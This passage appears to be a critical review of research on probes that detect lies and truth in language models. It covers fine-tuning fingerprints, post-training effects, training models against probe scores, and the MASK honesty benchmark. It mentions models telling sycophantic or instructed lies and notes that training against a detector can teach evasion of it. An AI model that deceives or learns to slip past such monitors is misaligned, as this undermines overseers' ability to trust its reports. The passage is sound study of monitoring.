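Before fine-tuning, the best AUROC ranged from 0.725 to 0.838, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.162 to 0.275. Only Pythia, the smallest model, did much worse when the questions changed to MMLU.

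The first two columns come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show that training on wrong answers makes dishonesty easier to find. Before fine-tuning, both kinds of text went through the same network, and the probe could use only the difference between correct and incorrect text. Afterwards, they went through two networks with different weights, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which network had produced the activations. The Llama probe reached an AUROC of 1 at the first layer, where the model has done little computation that could compare an answer with the facts it learned in training.

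Zolfaghari raised this problem and tested for it by training two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell these apart almost perfectly too, as the "unrelated fine-tuning" column shows. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a detectable trace in the activations whatever the training data contain. The good results on MMLU don't rule out this trace as an explanation, because they come from the original two adapters.

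Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from the fingerprint, since the two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05 in every model. This is weak evidence, because the similarity could be just as low if both probes had found only fingerprints. The difference between one pair of adapters need not resemble the difference between another pair, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Removing the fingerprint direction made the honesty probes less confident, and Zolfaghari concludes that the problem remains open.

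A more decisive control would train several pairs of honest and dishonest adapters from different random starting points, fit a probe on some of them, and test it on the others. If the probe still worked, it would be detecting a shared effect of learning wrong answers rather than a difference specific to one pair. Zolfaghari trained three such pairs for Gemma-2-2B but reports a separate probe for each. Another option is to compare honest and dishonest answers from a single fine-tuned network, so that the weights are the same for both.

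The last column is harder to explain. When Zolfaghari replaced some words in the questions with synonyms or changed the sentence structure, the AUROC fell almost to chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the questions' wording. But it would be strange for such a direction to work on new subjects and fail on paraphrases. The adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings, because the original computing environment was lost. If the probe came from one pair of adapters and the activations from another, a fingerprint would produce this result. Running the original questions through the adapters used in the paraphrase test would show which explanation is right.

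An attempt to steer the models along the direction was inconclusive. Pushing Llama's activations in either direction along it raised the rate of wrong answers, but much of its output was meaningless repetition.

### Kinds of truth that share a direction

Most models go through much broader training than this before release. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into a chat model that follows instructions. Ying and colleagues studied how post-training affects the directions that represent truth.

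They wrote or collected true and false statements of five types: definitions ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and moral judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. These probes again failed on sycophantic answers, which change to please the user, and on false statements that the user expects. A probe trained on the expected falsehoods also failed on ordinary statements, with an AUROC of about 0.28, which means it tended to rank false statements as more truthful than true ones.

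To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions with a modified cosine similarity:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. The modified similarity is 91/109, or 0.83, because the first unit accounts for most of the variance in both probes' scores.

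This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The close fit is partly expected, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a new probe's scores correlate with those of a probe that already works on that data, the new probe will usually work too. The result is still a useful warning that probes can look unrelated by ordinary cosine similarity but detect much the same thing.

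Comparing base and chat models suggests that post-training can make a probe generalize less well. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but moral judgements) detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The 70B chat model still contained the information, since the jointly trained probe could detect it, but someone with only factual statements to train on would have found less of it than in the base model. In two Qwen models, the same pattern appeared only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on the probes' weights.

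Part of this change may be in what the models believe rather than in how they represent lies. Ying and colleagues asked each question plainly, then again with a biography presenting the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. For comparison, they used cases where the same expert favoured the model's original answer, so a probe couldn't identify lies just by detecting agreement with the user. Yet a model might reasonably change its mind when a physics professor disagrees with it. If post-training makes models more likely to believe such users, their new answers are sincere, and a truth probe is right not to flag them.

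This experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training on honesty, because post-training teaches many things at once. Other kinds of training can also disrupt a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a deception probe with an AUROC of 0.261 after the model was trained with rewards that didn't involve the probe. As in the secret-bit game, a score this low doesn't show that the model has learned to hide what it knows.

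A direction that covers many kinds of truth may also work poorly for changing a model's answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the direction shared by all kinds lowered it by about 7%. The effects are small, and the shared direction partly reflects sycophancy, which factual questions don't involve.

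### Training on a probe's score

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a probe can itself teach a model to be honest. The researchers fitted probes to activations from honest answers and from lies told on instruction, then used the probes' scores to train Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A positive score z means "dishonest". The penalty for each token is a hinge loss:

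max(0, 1 + z)

Scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −2 give penalties of 1.5, 0.6 and 0. The penalty is zero for any score of −1 or below, so it doesn't push scores lower than that. A second term in the loss penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary requests, to protect its other abilities.

At each of 30 steps, the model answers 16 prompts, the probes score the tokens at 16 layers, and the penalty adjusts a LoRA adapter. The researchers then train the probes a little further on the original labelled examples, using the model's new activations. These updates matter because a model optimised against a detector can keep deceiving in ways the detector no longer picks up, as *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) also found.

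The researchers measured honesty on 100 prompts from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. Testers first ask a model a plain question to establish what it believes, then give it a prompt that pressures it to contradict that belief. In the benchmark's original tests, more capable models were more accurate but not necessarily more honest.

Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 when training used a single linear probe at each layer. It reached 0.70 with a group of 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions stayed about the same overall. With 100 prompts, each honesty score has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, so the results are too imprecise to show which group of probes works better. The researchers also used these prompts to choose the best checkpoint of each model, which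 probably inflates the gains somewhat.

It is less clear whether the model learned to be honest or only to refuse instructions to lie. In one test, a user asks for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen invents whistleblowers and a suppressed memo, while a trained version replies that the dinosaur was real and describes the fossils. The second reply is more honest but also less obedient. The probes had learned from lies told on instruction, so their labels may not have separated honesty from refusing such instructions. A model that tells fewer lies on request might still lie unprompted.

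### How well detection survived

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models and tested them on four datasets. Each test used 100 honest and 100 dishonest examples, and the table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Test data | Original model | Trained with a linear probe | Trained with 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the probes' training data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
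| Prompts used to train the model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A persuasion game | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Dishonesty was about as easy to detect after training as before, which supports the title's claim that the method preserves monitorability. However, detection was already mediocre on MASK, the benchmark the researchers used to measure the gain in honesty. The probe's score there fell from 0.73 to 0.69, a drop small enough to be chance. At 0.69, the probe would rank almost a third of pairs of honest and dishonest answers in the wrong order.

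The near-perfect scores also provide little evidence about whether the probes can detect the lies that the trained model still tells. The answers in the first two rows came from an existing dataset or from the original Qwen. The new probes therefore show that the trained model still encodes the difference between honest and dishonest text when it processes answers it didn't write. A stricter test would be to collect and label the trained model's own remaining lies, then check whether the probes detect them.

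The probes in the table were newly fitted, and a probe fitted earlier might have done worse. In parallel experiments on harmful requests, the directions of the continuously updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. A developer who trains a model this way would therefore need to refit any probe used to monitor it, which requires reliable labels.

### Different pressures on a concept

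In joint training of a CBM, the task loss rewards a unit for carrying extra information, which causes leakage, while the concept loss keeps the unit close to its labels. Training on a probe's score uses no labels for new answers. The loss rewards a score of −1 or lower for every token of every answer. This score is correct if the model has become honest. If the model still lies, a score that is equally low for lies and honest answers carries too little information to distinguish them. Concept accuracy doesn't detect leakage, but it would reveal this problem if someone had labelled examples of the model's current lies.

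Updating the probes keeps their scores tied to labelled examples, as the concept loss does in a CBM. The concept loss does this by changing the network until a fixed unit matches the labels, whereas these updates adjust the probe to follow a network that is changing for other reasons.

A probe's score also doesn't specify what a good answer would be. When the researchers used the method to reduce harmful replies, one model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other replies broke down into repetition. But in the honesty experiments, the answers remained coherent and relevant.

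### The missing honesty unit

One of Steerling-8B's few alignment-related concepts may be the closest thing to an honesty unit in a large language model. However, Madsen and colleagues labelled these concepts by what a passage is about, not by whether the model was lying.

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, trained a single vector on labels for truthful and false answers. They add the vector v to a middle layer's activations h:

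h ← h + strength × v

Training adjusts the vector v so that, at the last layer, truthful answers cluster around one direction and false answers around another. The model's own weights don't change. With only 32 labelled examples, plus unlabelled answers that the method labels itself, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.842, compared with 0.855 under full supervision. This is good evidence that a little supervision can make truth easier to read. But the labels mark whether an answer is correct, not whether the model believes it. Park and colleagues also add the vector only after the model has finished answering, so it can't affect the answer.

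Retraining a model isn't always necessary for probes to work better. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't change their models' weights, and found that every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) assigns honesty to a separate part of the model on a larger scale. It trains an honest persona in a LoRA adapter that stays off while the main model answers and can then be switched on to report what the main model did. This protects the main model's behaviour from side effects of the honesty training, which methods that train the shared weights can't guarantee. The main model's answers also don't depend on the adapter, whereas they would depend on a unit in a bottleneck.

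In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched trained models for individual neurons that encode truthfulness across different subjects. They used TruthfulQA to find these neurons, and suppressing them made the models do worse on that test and on others. This suggests that the models' answers depend on these neurons, although training didn't assign them to represent truth. The lower scores on other tests could also mean that the neurons help with answering questions in general.

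In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) describe a method that can assign such units in advance by letting the user choose which parts of a network each training example can change. They used it to confine particular abilities to chosen regions, even when they applied it to only some of the relevant data. An engineer could try to route examples of lying to one region of a language model and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without routing. The engineer would have to choose the examples as carefully as for a probe, since the region would learn whatever distinguishes them from the rest.
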